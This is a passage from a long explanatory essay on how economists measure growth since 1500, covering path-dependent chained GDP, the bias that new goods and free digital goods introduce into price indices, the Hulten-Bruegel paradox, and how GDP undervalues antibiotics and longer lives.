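Figures for the whole world are even less reliable. Maddison estimated world income per head at $566 in 1500, against about $7,600 in 2008, a 13-fold rise. The 1500 estimate relied heavily on assumption, since Maddison preferred to treat income per head in Asia and Africa as constant from 1500 to 1820, according to Equitable Growth. The same page describes an alternative based on the pattern before the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more world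 income per head. Anyone who thinks that income drove population growth can use this pattern to estimate income from population growth. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who called Maddison's pre-1820 figures "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages".

Unlike changing the growth estimates, changing the benchmark leaves measured growth the same. A higher British figure for 1990 raises the figure for 1500 in proportion, but it changes how Britain compares with other countries. Bolt and colleagues show that projecting back from a modern benchmark puts Switzerland's income in 1872 at over 150 percent of the American level, while direct evidence from the period puts it at 67 percent. They therefore published one series for comparing countries and another for comparing growth over time.

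Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, have since changed the database's approach again. They returned to the 1990 benchmark, added the 2011 benchmark for later years, and corrected the comparison between the United States and Britain. In an earlier OECD chapter, they had tested three methods against independent comparisons from before 1940. Switching to 2011 prices did not improve the match, and using every benchmark since 1950 produced incomes below subsistence for many countries.

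Estimates of past incomes can be checked against subsistence, because people must have eaten enough to survive. China's official growth rates since 1950, projected back from a modern benchmark, imply that the Chinese lived well below subsistence between 1890 and the early 1950s. The economist Harry Wu's lower growth estimates remove most of this problem, which suggests that the official rates overstate growth.

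English day wages had no upward trend between 1270 and 1870, while GDP per head grew several-fold. Broadberry attributes most of the gap to a long rise in the number of days people worked each year. Clark's series for Britain assumes that days worked stayed constant, so it closely follows day wages and shows little growth before the Industrial Revolution. If Broadberry is right, part of the growth after 1500 came from harder work, which Kuznets called the reverse side of income. In that case, a multiple of 22 includes what people produced on the extra days but does not subtract the days off they lost.

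### What would "22 times richer" mean?

The natural reading is that someone in 1500 with 22 times the average income would have lived as well as an average Briton today. Economists have exact names for sums of this kind. Write e(p, u) for the least money that buys the living standard u at prices p. For the change from 1500 to today:

Equivalent variation = e(prices of 1500, living standard of today) − income in 1500

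Compensating variation = income today − e(prices of today, living standard of 1500)

The equivalent variation is the extra money that would make a person in 1500 as well off as a person today. The compensating variation is the money a person today could lose and still be as well off as a person in 1500. The names swap if the comparison runs from today to 1500. If a time machine took someone from today to 1500, the money needed to make up for having only the goods of 1500 would be the compensating variation of that trip and the equivalent variation of the trip forwards.

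The choice between these questions wouldn't matter if everyone had the same homothetic tastes and the same goods were on sale throughout. Today's living standard would then cost the same multiple of what the 1500 living standard costs, whichever year's prices were used, and accurately measured real GDP would grow by that multiple. With actual tastes and new goods, the two questions can have very different answers, and either question can have no answer.

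### The Golden Horde

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. More horses make people better off, but each extra horse adds less, and welfare approaches a ceiling. If that ceiling is below the welfare of a middle-class American today, no number of horses would make someone in the Horde as well off, so the equivalent variation is infinite.

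This is a problem for any single number called "real consumption". Such a number should double when the quantity of everything doubles, so it goes to infinity as the number of horses does. If a higher number always means a better life, the American's consumption must be more than infinite.

Measured growth can look ordinary in a small numerical version of Trammell's model. Suppose each kind of good gives 1 − 1/c points of wellbeing to someone who has c units of it, and nothing to someone with one unit or less. Two units give half a point, three give two thirds, and no quantity gives a full point. Every unit always costs $1.

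| | Past | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of goods on sale | 10 | 20 |
| Income | $20 | $60 |
| Units bought of each kind | 2 | 3 |
| Wellbeing | 5 | 13.3 |
| Limit that unlimited money approaches | 10 | 20 |

Prices never change, so real GDP triples. No income in the past could have bought 13.3 points, so the equivalent variation is infinite. The compensating variation is only $40, because someone today can reach the past level of 5 points with $20, by buying two units each of ten kinds of goods. Valued in today's money, people are three times as well off as in the past.

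The compensating variation can fail too. The past may have had something that money can no longer buy, such as an empty coastline, and perhaps no income today could make up for losing it. Free goods today might also give someone with no money a better life than the average person had in 1500. The income needed today to match that life would then be zero, and actual income today would be infinitely many times larger.

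Some new products don't raise the ceiling. A loaf of bread twice the size of the old one, for example, is no better than two old loaves. Growth models since the economist Paul Romer's work in 1990 have usually treated new goods as close substitutes for old ones, so that enough of the old goods can always make up for lacking the new. Trammell's model treats them as complements. Trammell acknowledges that in practice some new goods are substitutes and others are complements, but the argument needs only some important ones to be complements.

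One objection is that someone with a million horses would be a ruler like Genghis Khan, and might enjoy that status more than an American enjoys a dishwasher. Trammell responds by imagining that everyone in the Horde has more horses in the same proportion. The comparison is then between a middle-class member of a horse-rich society and a middle-class American, neither of whom outranks their neighbours.

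Correcting the price index gives a better number for some new goods, but for others there is no right number. Economists who notice that life has improved by more than the statistics show often conclude that statisticians have overstated inflation. The economist William Nordhaus proposed valuing a new kind of good by finding the "reservation income", the income at which a person without the good would be as well off as they are with it. Trammell calls the general approach "the common mistake", because the reservation income may not exist.

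The subsistence floor also limits how far such corrections can go. If incomes had really grown 100-fold since 1500, today's $24,000 would imply an average English income of $240 in 1500, well below the $400 people needed to survive. Asterisk concludes that such growth would require either impossibly low incomes in the past or far higher incomes today than people seem to have.

London gives a more realistic version of the Golden Horde example. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* suggests that a person with typical preferences would prefer large enough quantities of the goods in the London of 2025 to unlimited goods from the London of 1500. Unlimited goods in 1500 would include any number of servants, musicians, horses and furs, but no anaesthetic and no phone calls to relatives abroad.

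This claim is weaker than the one about the Horde, since it leaves open how much someone in 2025 must have. An average Londoner today might accept life in 1500 with a thousand times the average income of the time, while a rich one might refuse at any income. The claim is also about preferences, and Trammell supports it with intuition rather than evidence of what people would choose. It is plausible, especially for people who expect to need surgery. But even a finite equivalent variation could be very far from 22 times the income of 1500, and the official figure cannot be used to work out how far.

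### Growth depends on the order of events

The multiple of 22 comes from a chained index, so calculating it doesn't require estimating how much a Tudor farmer would have paid for a smartphone. But the result depends on the path that prices and quantities took between 1500 and today, as well as on their values at those two dates.

On a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group, Trammell described two versions of American history that are physically identical in 1950 and again in 2025. In one, the microwave arrived in 2006 and the iPhone in 1971. Unless everyone has the same unchanging, homothetic tastes, chained growth from 1950 to 2025 can differ between such histories even when measured perfectly, and any growth figure is possible under some history. Trammell concluded that real GDP "is not a quantity".

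Anson Ho, the interviewer, preferred to call chained GDP a quantity that depends on history, though he regarded the difference as one of wording. Physicists accept such quantities. The work done in moving an object can depend on the route, while a system's internal energy depends only on its current state. Either way, chained GDP is more like work than internal energy, although people usually read it as a measure of an economy's current state.

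An economy with two goods shows the effect exactly. Suppose everyone's wellbeing is log(x₁) + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods and log is the natural logarithm. The economy moves from 1 unit of each good to 10 units of good 1 and 9 units of good 2.

Prices are proportional to marginal utilities. The marginal utility of good 1 is 1/x₁, so spending on it is always 1/x₁ × x₁, or 1. The marginal utility of good 2 is always 1, so spending on it is x₂. Good 1's share of spending is therefore 1/(1 + x₂), which is 50 percent when there is one unit of good 2 and 10 percent when there are nine.

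| | Good 1 grows first | Good 2 grows first |
|---|---|---|
| Good 1's share of spending while it grows | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| Growth from the tenfold rise in good 1 | 10^0.5 = 3.16-fold | 10^0.1 = 1.26-fold |
| Growth from the ninefold rise in good 2 | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Total chained growth | 15.8-fold | 6.3-fold |

Adding up good 2's contribution as its share of spending rises from 50 to 90 percent gives the factor of 5, or (1 + 9) ÷ (1 + 1). Good 1 grows tenfold in both histories, but its growth counts for much more when it happens early, while people still spend half their money on it. Both economies end with the same goods and wellbeing, yet their measured growth differs by a factor of 2.5.

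The same effect made GDP grow 25-fold in Wentworth's economy while the economy returned to its starting point. Here, going up by the first route and down by the other multiplies real GDP by 2.5 on every round trip, which is how some history can produce any number. Collecting data more often would not fix this, because the example already assumes that statisticians track every price and quantity continuously.

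New goods can have the same effect. In another of Trammell's examples, an economy has only food, which grows 5 percent a year, until somebody invents string quartets, whose number grows 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and real GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls. People then have as much food as if quartets had never been invented, but real GDP is lower.

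Changes in who has money also affect measured growth. If one group loves boats and another loves gardens, growth in boat production counts for more when the boat lovers are rich. Total measured growth since 1500 therefore depends partly on the order in which groups became rich.

### Can economists remove the effect of the order?

Trammell says index-number theorists understood this problem long ago, but complains that far too many other economists have forgotten it. In *Divisia Index Numbers* (1973), Charles Hulten worked out when a continuously chained index depends only on its end points. Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy reviewed the theory the following year in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*.

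Newer methods remove the dependence on order by using e(p, u) to calculate how much money each living standard would cost at one chosen set of prices. With the price of good 2 set at $1, income in the two-good economy is $2 at the start and $10 at the end, when good 1 costs 10 cents.

| Prices used | Cost of the starting living standard | Cost of the final living standard | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
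| Starting prices | $2.00 | $12.30 | 6.2-fold |
| Final prices | $0.27 | $10.00 | 37-fold |

These answers do not depend on which good grew first. They still differ from each other by a factor of six, because the starting living standard costs very little at the final prices. For $0.27, a person can buy 2.7 units of good 1 and be as well off as with the original unit of each good. The remedy makes the answer depend on the choice of prices instead of on history, but one can at least state that choice openly.

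In practice, nobody can observe what people would buy at a living standard they don't have. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2023) shows how to replace the spending shares that statisticians observe with the shares people would choose at a fixed living standard. *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2024) estimates the size of this correction from differences between what richer and poorer households buy in the same year. It finds that the usual method understates average American household consumption in 1955, valued at 2019 prices, by more than a tenth. That is a modest error for 64 years of growth, far smaller than the gap in the two-good example.

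The correction is much harder to extend to 1500. Rich households in 1955 bought many of the things that average households bought later, so their spending is some guide to what others would buy as they became richer. But even the richest household in 1500 couldn't buy a refrigerator or an air ticket, so spending records from the time can't show how people would value today's goods. If no amount of the goods available in 1500 could provide today's living standard, the cost of that standard at 1500 prices is infinite under this method too.

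### Rankings survive better than ratios

Path dependence does not undermine Trammell's trust in GDP as a way of ranking times and places. At any date, people in a country with higher GDP per head can usually afford more of the goods on sale in every country. Over a few years, most changes in GDP come from booms and recessions that raise or lower the output of nearly everything. Over centuries, the output of old goods has grown and new ones have arrived, so GDP and living standards have risen together. A different order of events might change Britain's multiple since 1500 from 22 to some other number, but it is hard to find a plausible history in which the England of 1500 comes out richer than Britain today.

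The ranking becomes less reliable when two societies have similar incomes but live centuries apart. Asterisk gives the Maddison Project's figure for GDP per head in Roman Italy in the year 1 as $1,407 in 2011 dollars, close to the $1,367 of Madagascar in 2022. The Roman figure comes from a handful of surviving prices and wages. Even if it is accurate, similar GDP per head does not show that the two lives were equally good, because people in Madagascar can buy some things that no Roman emperor could, including mobile phones and antibiotics.

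Forecasts of explosive growth depend on ratios, which are the weaker part of the record. At 30 percent a year, an economy would grow 22-fold in about 12 years, as much as measured British income per head has grown since 1500. Trammell points out that 25 years at that pace would create a gap that is, in some sense, larger than the one between a middle-class life today and bare subsistence. He says he has no idea how people that rich would choose between more of the same goods and new kinds of goods.

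## How much growth is missed when new and better goods appear?

The official growth record leaves out much of the benefit of new goods, even goods that people would readily trade for a modest sum of money, because of how statisticians turn spending into quantities. For most of what households buy, BEA divides spending by a price index, usually a component of the Consumer Price Index (CPI), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles. If the index overstates inflation by one percentage point a year, measured real growth is about one point too low. Most of the debate about missed growth is therefore about price indices.

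### How a new good enters the index

BLS price collectors return to the same shops to price the same items. In the mid-1990s, BLS redrew its sample of shops and items in a fifth of its areas each year, so a new item took about five years on average to enter the sample, according to *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996). Wholly new kinds of product took longer. Cars entered the CPI only in 1935, and video recorders entered in 1987, about a decade after shops began selling them in volume. Room air conditioners appeared in the Sears mail-order catalogue in 1952 but did not enter the CPI until 1964, according to *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox* (Gordon, 2021).

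BLS adds a new item to its price index without changing the index's level, so only the item's later price changes count. The index therefore misses the price falls of the item's early years, which are often the steepest, and the benefit of being able to buy the good at all.

### The price at which nobody would buy

In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed solving this by treating a good that doesn't exist yet as if it were on sale at a price so high that nobody would buy it. The lowest such price is called the reservation price. The good's arrival then becomes an ordinary price cut, from the reservation price to the launch price.

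*Quality Change in the CPI* (Hulten, 1997) explains the idea with a price of $1 and a reservation price of $2. A new gadget with these prices might have a straight-line demand curve, with sales rising from zero at $2 to 100 gadgets at $1. The first buyer would have paid almost $2 and the hundredth only $1, but everyone pays $1. On a graph with price on the vertical axis and the number sold on the horizontal axis, the area between the demand curve and the $1 price is a triangle 100 gadgets wide and $1 high, so the consumer surplus is $50.

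Suppose the country spends $10,000 a year, the prices of all other goods stay the same, and buyers cut their other spending by $100 to pay for the gadgets.

1. The usual method shows $10,000 of spending in both years and no change in prices, so it gives zero growth.
2. Hicks's method gives the gadget a price of $2 in the year before launch. At that year's prices, output rises from $10,000 to $9,900 + $200, or 1 percent.
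3. At the prices of the launch year, output is $10,000 in both years, so growth is zero.
4. The Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two, gives growth of 0.5 percent. That is $50, the area of the triangle.

If the gadget had gone on sale at $2 and become 10 cents cheaper each year, and statisticians had tracked its price from the start, a chained index would have shown almost the same 0.5 percent without an estimate of the reservation price. Much of the problem therefore arises because statisticians add new goods to the index late. The rest comes from goods that are already cheap when they first go on sale, and above all from free goods.

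Economists have to estimate a new good's reservation price, the price at which demand falls to zero, because they can't observe it. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated it for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. A large gain seemed unlikely because the company already sold plain and Honey-Nut Cheerios. Hausman used supermarket sales in several cities to estimate how buyers switch between cereals when prices change. The estimated reservation price was $7.14, against an average price of $3.48, which implies that the new cereal was worth $78.1 million a year to American consumers, or 31 cents a person. The launch also let General Mills charge slightly more for its other Cheerios, which cut the gain to $66.8 million.

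Hausman then extended the result to the whole industry. Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of cereal sales. If their reservation prices were also about twice their actual prices, the CPI for cereal was roughly 25 percent too high, or 20 percent after allowing for companies' higher prices on their other brands. This estimate seems too high because it counts the full gap between the two prices as a gain on every box. With a straight demand curve, the average buyer would gain only half the gap, as in the gadget example, and the CPI for cereal would be about 12 percent too high over the decade.

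The estimated gain depends heavily on the shape of the demand curve. When Hausman used a formula popular with economic theorists, which treats every cereal as an equally close substitute for every other, his estimate was about three times as large. Bresnahan and Gordon worry instead that shoppers may simply like novelty. If fashion moves from high hemlines to low ones and back again, counting each switch as a new good would show endless progress where there is none. They also point out that each new food takes "stomach space" from an old one.

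### When an old good gets better

Most new products are new versions of old ones. BLS's basic technique is the matched-model method, which compares an item's price only with that of the identical item a month earlier. This works until the item disappears from the shop. In the mid-1990s about 4 percent of items disappeared each month, and BLS had to decide how much of the price difference between the old item and its replacement was inflation and how much was better quality.

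Suppose a shop sold a laptop with 10 gigabytes of memory for $500 last month and replaced it this month with a 20-gigabyte model at $600.

- If BLS treats the two models as the same good, the price has risen 20 percent.
- With the "link" method, BLS assumes that the old model's price would have moved like the prices of similar goods. If those did not change, BLS treats the whole $100 difference as quality, and the recorded price change is zero.
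- With hedonic adjustment, statisticians estimate from the prices of many laptops what each feature is worth to buyers. If each gigabyte adds $20, the extra memory is worth $200. The new model costs the equivalent of $400 for the old one, a price fall of 20 percent.

The link method works well when makers charge as much extra as the improvement is worth. In Hulten's counterexample, a new detergent costs the same $1 as the old one but cleans three times as well. The price of getting clothes clean has fallen by two thirds, but the link method shows no change. Hedonic adjustment handles such improvements well when the new product has more of some measurable feature, such as memory. It works poorly for a good that does something no earlier good did.

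Official figures already include some quality improvement, and they may sometimes overstate it. Clothing makers often raise their prices when they introduce a new style, and the link method counts these increases as better quality. In 1995, the raw prices of the items that the economists Brent Moulton and Karin Moses studied rose 4.72 percent, and BLS attributed 1.76 percentage points of that to quality. Hulten calculated that the quality part would fall to about 0.8 points if the linked items had improved only in the same proportion as the items whose quality BLS assessed directly.

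### What light costs

Economists can avoid having to compare different products directly by pricing what the products do. William Nordhaus did this for light. People have lit their homes with wood fires, candles, oil lamps, gas and electricity, but a lumen, the standard unit of light output, is the same whatever produces it. An incandescent 60-watt bulb gives about 860 lumens.

The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* reports that Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood in an open fire and recorded its light with a Minolta light meter for the three hours it lasted. He then bought a Roman oil lamp and measured its light as it burned sesame oil. He combined these measurements with records of later lamps to build a series showing how much light each source produces from a given amount of energy. Most of the figures below come from the website Human Progress, which reproduces his results.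 The open-fire figure is calculated from his finding that the best lamp of 1992 was 30,000 times as efficient as an open fire.

| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Open wood fire | about 0.002 |
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Candle made from whale wax | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
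| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

Combining these figures with fuel prices and wages gives the price of light. Nordhaus estimated that people in the Stone Age worked 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours, a little more than an hour's light from that 60-watt bulb. By 1800 the same amount of light took about five hours of work. The 1992 fluorescent bulb needs about 15 watt-hours of electricity to produce it. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about a seventh of a cent, or half a second's work for someone earning $10 an hour. In an interview broadcast by the radio station WFDD, Nordhaus called the pattern "economic history in a nutshell", with modest improvements from Babylonian times until about 1800 and enormous ones afterwards.

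Before adjusting for inflation, light in 1992 cost one three-hundredth of what it cost in 1800. Nordhaus compared this with a conventional price index, which tracks the prices of fuels instead of light, and found a gap of 3.6 percent a year. Over 192 years that gap compounds to a factor of about 900, so the fuel index must have risen roughly threefold while the price of light fell 300-fold.

The gap was so large because a conventional index tracks the price of candles while people buy candles, then the price of kerosene after they switch. If a household pays $3 for an evening's light from candles and $1 for the same light from a kerosene lamp, switching cuts the price of light by two thirds, but neither the price of a pound of candles nor the price of a gallon of kerosene has changed. The index misses the saving from every such switch.

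This matters less for growth in the whole economy than the factor of 900 suggests. If people spent 1 percent of their money on lighting, correcting the index would add less than 0.04 percentage points a year to growth. To estimate the bias for the whole economy, Nordhaus had to guess how closely other goods resembled lighting. He sorted goods into three groups, from those that have hardly changed, such as food eaten at home, to those that technology has transformed, such as transport. According to official figures, American real wages rose 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus put the rise at 40-fold using his low estimate of the bias, about 0.5 percent a year, and at 190-fold using his high estimate, about 1.4 percent.

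### A hundred years of catalogues

DeLong (1997), in *Slouching Towards Utopia?*, made a similar comparison across many products. He took prices from the 1895 catalogue of Montgomery Ward, then the largest American mail-order company, and calculated how many hours of an average worker's output it took to pay for each item.

| Item | Hours in 1895 | Hours in 1997 | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
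| One-speed bicycle | 260 | 7.2 | 36 |
| Cushioned office chair | 24 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Steinway piano | 2,400 | 1,108 | 2.2 |
| Silver teaspoon | 26 | 34 | 0.8 |

The average improvement across all such goods is about eightfold. A person who mainly wants bicycles is 36 times as rich as in 1895, but one who mainly wants silver teaspoons is poorer.

The comparison only covers goods that existed at both dates. DeLong's example of what this leaves out is music at home, which in 1895 required a piano and someone who could play it. In 1997, a portable stereo and one CD cost about 10 hours' work, 240 times less than the piano did in 1895. If people want a piano, the figure to use is 2.2, the fall in the piano's own price, but if they want music, it is 240. Neither figure is exactly right, because live and recorded music are different experiences.

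DeLong thought it might be most accurate to call the question of how much richer people have become meaningless, because nobody in the 1890s could buy a modern middle-class life. For those who insist on a single number, he suggested about 30-fold in a century. He reached it by adding 1.5 percentage points a year to official growth, based on a guess by Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve.

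Bresnahan and Gordon ask whether you would rather spend $1,000 from the Sears catalogue of 1893, at 1893 prices, or from the one of 1993. Most people would like to spend the first few hundred dollars in 1893, when steak cost 50 cents a pound, and the rest on the electronics of 1993. The official price index rose more than tenfold over the century, but Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would need only three to seven times as much money in 1993 to be as well off. If the true figure is five times, the index overstated inflation by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

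### Estimates for the whole economy

In 1995 the US Senate's finance committee appointed a group of economists led by Michael Boskin to examine the CPI, which determines yearly increases in pensions and other federal payments. The Boskin Commission concluded in 1996 that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. According to Hulten, new and better products accounted for 0.6 points, substitution bias for 0.4, and shoppers' move to discount shops for 0.1. Chain-weighting already removes some of the substitution bias from real GDP, so the 0.6 points are the most relevant to measuring growth.

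The commission had few independent studies to work with. Zvi Griliches, one of its members, had warned that the estimates of the bias were "guesstimates" that partly relied on one another. Moulton added that researchers tend to study goods for which they already suspect a bias, such as computers and prescription drugs.

Later reviews lowered the figure somewhat. David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd of the Federal Reserve Board put the total at about 0.9 points in 2003, and Moulton put it at 0.85 in 2018. Both attributed a little under 0.4 points to new and better products. Even that much adds up over decades. According to Klenow's *Measuring Consumption Growth* (2003), official figures show American consumption per person growing 2.4 percent a year from 1960 to 2000, a 2.6-fold rise. Adding 0.4 points a year would make it a 3-fold rise, and adding 0.6 points would make it a 3.3-fold rise.

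Philippe Aghion and colleagues examined the link method in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019). When a company drives a rival's product off the market with a better one, statisticians often assume that the vanished product's price would have changed like those of the surviving products. But products are often displaced where quality has improved most, so the survivors are a biased sample.

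Economists can estimate the missed growth from market shares. If new products offered no better value than old ones, the surviving products would keep their share of sales. Suppose a 1 percent price advantage raises a product's sales by 3 percent relative to its rivals. If the surviving products lose 1.5 percent of their market share in a year, new products must have lowered the true price level by about 0.5 percent more than the index shows. Aghion and colleagues used new and closing business sites in US census data as a stand-in for new and vanished products. They found about half a point of missing growth a year from 1983 to 2013, mostly from hotels and restaurants rather than manufacturing. The missing growth did not increase much after 2005, so it cannot explain why measured growth slowed around then.

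### Paying people to give up Facebook

Market shares and reservation prices are of little use when a good is free. GDP can fall when a free good replaces one people used to buy, as Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias. In *GDP-B*, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP (the B stands for benefits). They value these goods by offering people money to go without them.

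In the main experiment, researchers offer each participant a sum, such as $40, to stop using Facebook for a month, and the participant accepts or refuses. The researchers carry out some of the offers, chosen at random, so that participants have a reason to answer honestly. They vary the sum between participants, which lets them trace out a demand curve even though nobody has paid for the product.

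Brynjolfsson (2025), in a conference talk also titled *GDP-B*, reported that in 2016 and 2017 the median American user wanted about $38 to give up Facebook for a month. Including this value would have raised US growth between 2003 and 2017 by 0.05 points a year, from 1.83 to 1.87 percent (figures rounded). The talk also reported a later study of 40,000 people in 13 countries, which found a median of $31, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. It put the surplus from 24 categories of digital goods in the United States at about $900 a month, or 18 percent of average income.

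If all $900 had arrived between 2000 and 2025, it would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. The true figure is probably lower. The total allows for people switching from Google Maps to Apple Maps, but not from social media to news sites, so it may count some benefits twice. Digital goods also replaced things that people valued in 2000, such as paper maps. People may also demand a lot of money to give up something that isn't good for them. Brynjolfsson cites research by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who found that lack of self-control causes 31 percent of social media use.

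Digital photography shows how much the answer depends on the demand curve. According to Brynjolfsson, people took 80 billion photos in 2000, at about 50 cents each, and 1.6 trillion in 2021, at no cost per photo. The lost sales of film and developing were worth about $40 billion a year. The photos of 2021 would be worth $800 billion at the old price, but few people would take that many at that price. If the demand curve is a straight line between the two points, consumers gained $420 billion a year. If people would not pay even a few cents for most of the extra photos, the gain is much smaller.

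### The Hulten-Bruegel paradox

These estimates cover a few decades or the past two centuries, and they look modest. Hulten, who discussed Nordhaus's chapter at a conference, showed what they imply when carried further back. Dividing average US disposable income in 1991, about $17,200, by each of the three estimates of wage growth since 1800 gives average income in 1800 in 1991 dollars.

| Growth in real wages, 1800–1992 | Implied income in 1800 |
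|---|---|
| 13-fold (official) | $1,300 |
| 40-fold (low bias) | $430 |
| 190-fold (high bias) | $90 |

Nobody can live on $90 a year. Gordon repeated the exercise with household incomes and found that the high estimate implies that the median household of 1800 had an income of $143 a year in 1992 prices. That is 39 cents a day, which would buy 1.3 pounds of potatoes and leave nothing for clothes or shelter.

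Gordon then extended the same bias back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died, and assumed that official figures would show no growth between then and 1800. On these assumptions, real wages would have risen 5,482-fold by 1992, and the median household of 1569 would have lived on $5.59 a year, enough to buy 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day. Yet the people in Bruegel's paintings often look well fed and warmly dressed, with solid houses behind them. Gordon called this puzzle the Hulten-Bruegel paradox.

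The English estimates for 1500 make the constraint more precise. They are about $1,100 per person, against a subsistence floor of $400. If today's figure is correct and growth has been understated by 0.5 points a year for five centuries, the corrected figure for 1500 is about $90. The largest bias over that period that keeps it above $400 is 0.2 points a year. A bias of 0.5 points that began only two centuries ago would lower it to almost exactly $400, which is hard to reconcile with the meat and ale in the English diet.

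Gordon's explanation is that official indices must at some time have understated price increases for some important goods. The CPI for clothes rose 7.6-fold between 1914 and 1993, while the price of the median dress in the Sears catalogue rose 32.7-fold. Better quality does not explain the gap, since the early dresses had, if anything, finer fabrics and more decoration. A hedonic index from about 6,500 dresses rose much faster than a matched-model index from the same catalogues, which suggests that the matched-model method missed price increases that came with new styles. Sears may have moved upmarket, which would exaggerate the gap with the CPI but would not explain why the two methods gave different results for the same dresses. Gordon found the same kind of error for rents in a companion study. Food, clothing and housing took most of a poor household's budget, so such errors could offset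 much of the bias in other goods.

*How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?* (DeLong, 1998) adjusted the official record since the American Civil War for the Boskin Commission's estimate of inflation bias, which turned an eightfold rise in output per worker into a 32-fold one. This implied that workers in 1867 lived like someone with $4,000 a year in 1998. DeLong thought this "very unreasonable", because a person with so little money spends nearly all of it on food, clothes and shelter. New goods benefit only those who can afford them, and the poor of 1998 had gained much less from a century of inventions than the middle class had.

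I find DeLong's explanation the more fundamental of the two.

Dividing a modern income by 190 applies a middle-class price index to somebody who is starving, which would be a mistake even if every price index were accurate. Nordhaus's corrected index measures the gain to someone who buys a typical modern mixture of goods, including the ones that improved most. A person on $90 a year buys almost none of the goods that improved most, so a price index for that person would mostly follow potatoes and rent, whose quality has changed little.

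### How much of the correction survives

For recent decades, it is reasonable to add roughly half a percentage point a year to measured growth. The later reviews of the CPI found a similar figure, and Aghion and colleagues reached it with a different method and data. Estimates of digital surplus are of a similar size, though much less certain. A correction of one point or more would be right only if most of the economy were mismeasured as badly as lighting, and the evidence on clothing and rents counts against that. This evidence doesn't support applying a fixed yearly correction to the centuries before 1800.

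Even if official figures missed a full percentage point of growth a year, growth would be 3 percent instead of 2, still far below 30 percent. The correction matters more for comparisons over long periods. If the figures missed half a point a year for a century, people would end up about 1.6 times as rich as the figures show.

Trammell notes that a perfect survey could, in principle, remove this bias entirely. Statisticians would ask what each consumer would pay for the first units of every new good, including free ones, and add that value to growth in the year the good appeared. Measured growth would still be path dependent unless everyone had the same homothetic tastes. The earlier two-good economy has this problem even though no new good ever appears, so a perfect survey would change nothing there.

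## What are antibiotics and longer lives worth in the growth record?

The banker Nathan Rothschild was probably the richest person in the world when an infected abscess killed him in 1836, at the age of 58. His fortune equalled about 0.6 percent of British national income. Trammell and Jones (2026) point out in *When GDP Misleads*, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, that $10 of antibiotics could probably have cured him. He would presumably have paid most of his fortune for them, but they did not exist.

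### How GDP records a medicine

GDP counts what patients, insurers and governments spend on a medicine, so a $10 course of antibiotics adds $10 whether it saves a life or shortens a sore throat. If American doctors prescribed 250 million such courses a year, the total would be $2.5 billion, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of GDP.

Price indices capture little of the value of better health. Like other new goods, a new drug doesn't change the index when it arrives, and afterwards statisticians mostly track the price of the treatment rather than the health it produces. If a $10 drug replaces a $50,000 hospital stay, spending on that illness falls by $49,990, and the patient's survival isn't counted.

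GDP records some of the benefit indirectly, since people who survive keep working. But they also add to the population, so total output and the number of people rise together, and GDP per person barely changes and can even fall. For example, we can compare a life of 80 years with one of 110, assuming that the same number of people are born every year and each worker produces $100,000 a year.

| | Live to 80, work 45 years | Live to 110, work 45 years | Live to 110, work 75 years |
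|---|---|---|---|
| Share of life spent working | 56 percent | 41 percent | 68 percent |
| GDP per person | $56,250 | $40,900 | $68,200 |
| Output over a whole life | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |

If people spend the extra 30 years in retirement, GDP per person falls 27 percent, although each person produces as much over a lifetime as before and lives much longer. If they work through the extra years, it rises 21 percent. Either way, the change reflects how much people work, not how much they enjoy being alive.

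### A cheap pill that extends life

Suppose a company sells a pill that adds these 30 years by preventing most diseases of old age. The country's GDP is $10 trillion, of which $2 trillion is spent on health care. Giving everybody the pill costs $100 billion a year, and spending on other health care falls to $500 billion. The effect on GDP in the first years depends on what the doctors, nurses and drug makers do next.

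| $ billion | Before the pill | Health workers move to equally productive jobs | Health workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Pills | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 9,400 | 8,000 |
| GDP | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,600 |

Measured output falls 14 percent if nobody re-employs the health workers. It falls by less if they find less productive jobs, or if families respond to smaller medical bills by working fewer hours. It doesn't fall if the workers move to equally productive jobs and people spend the savings on other things. In a flexible economy, a cheap cure therefore leaves GDP unchanged.

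Statisticians could do better by treating the pill as a cheaper way of getting the care it replaces. In the second case, people get the health that used to cost $2 trillion, plus $1.4 trillion more of everything else. The Fisher index for the change is about 1.15, so real GDP would rise about 15 percent. That would count the saving on treatment but not the 30 extra years.

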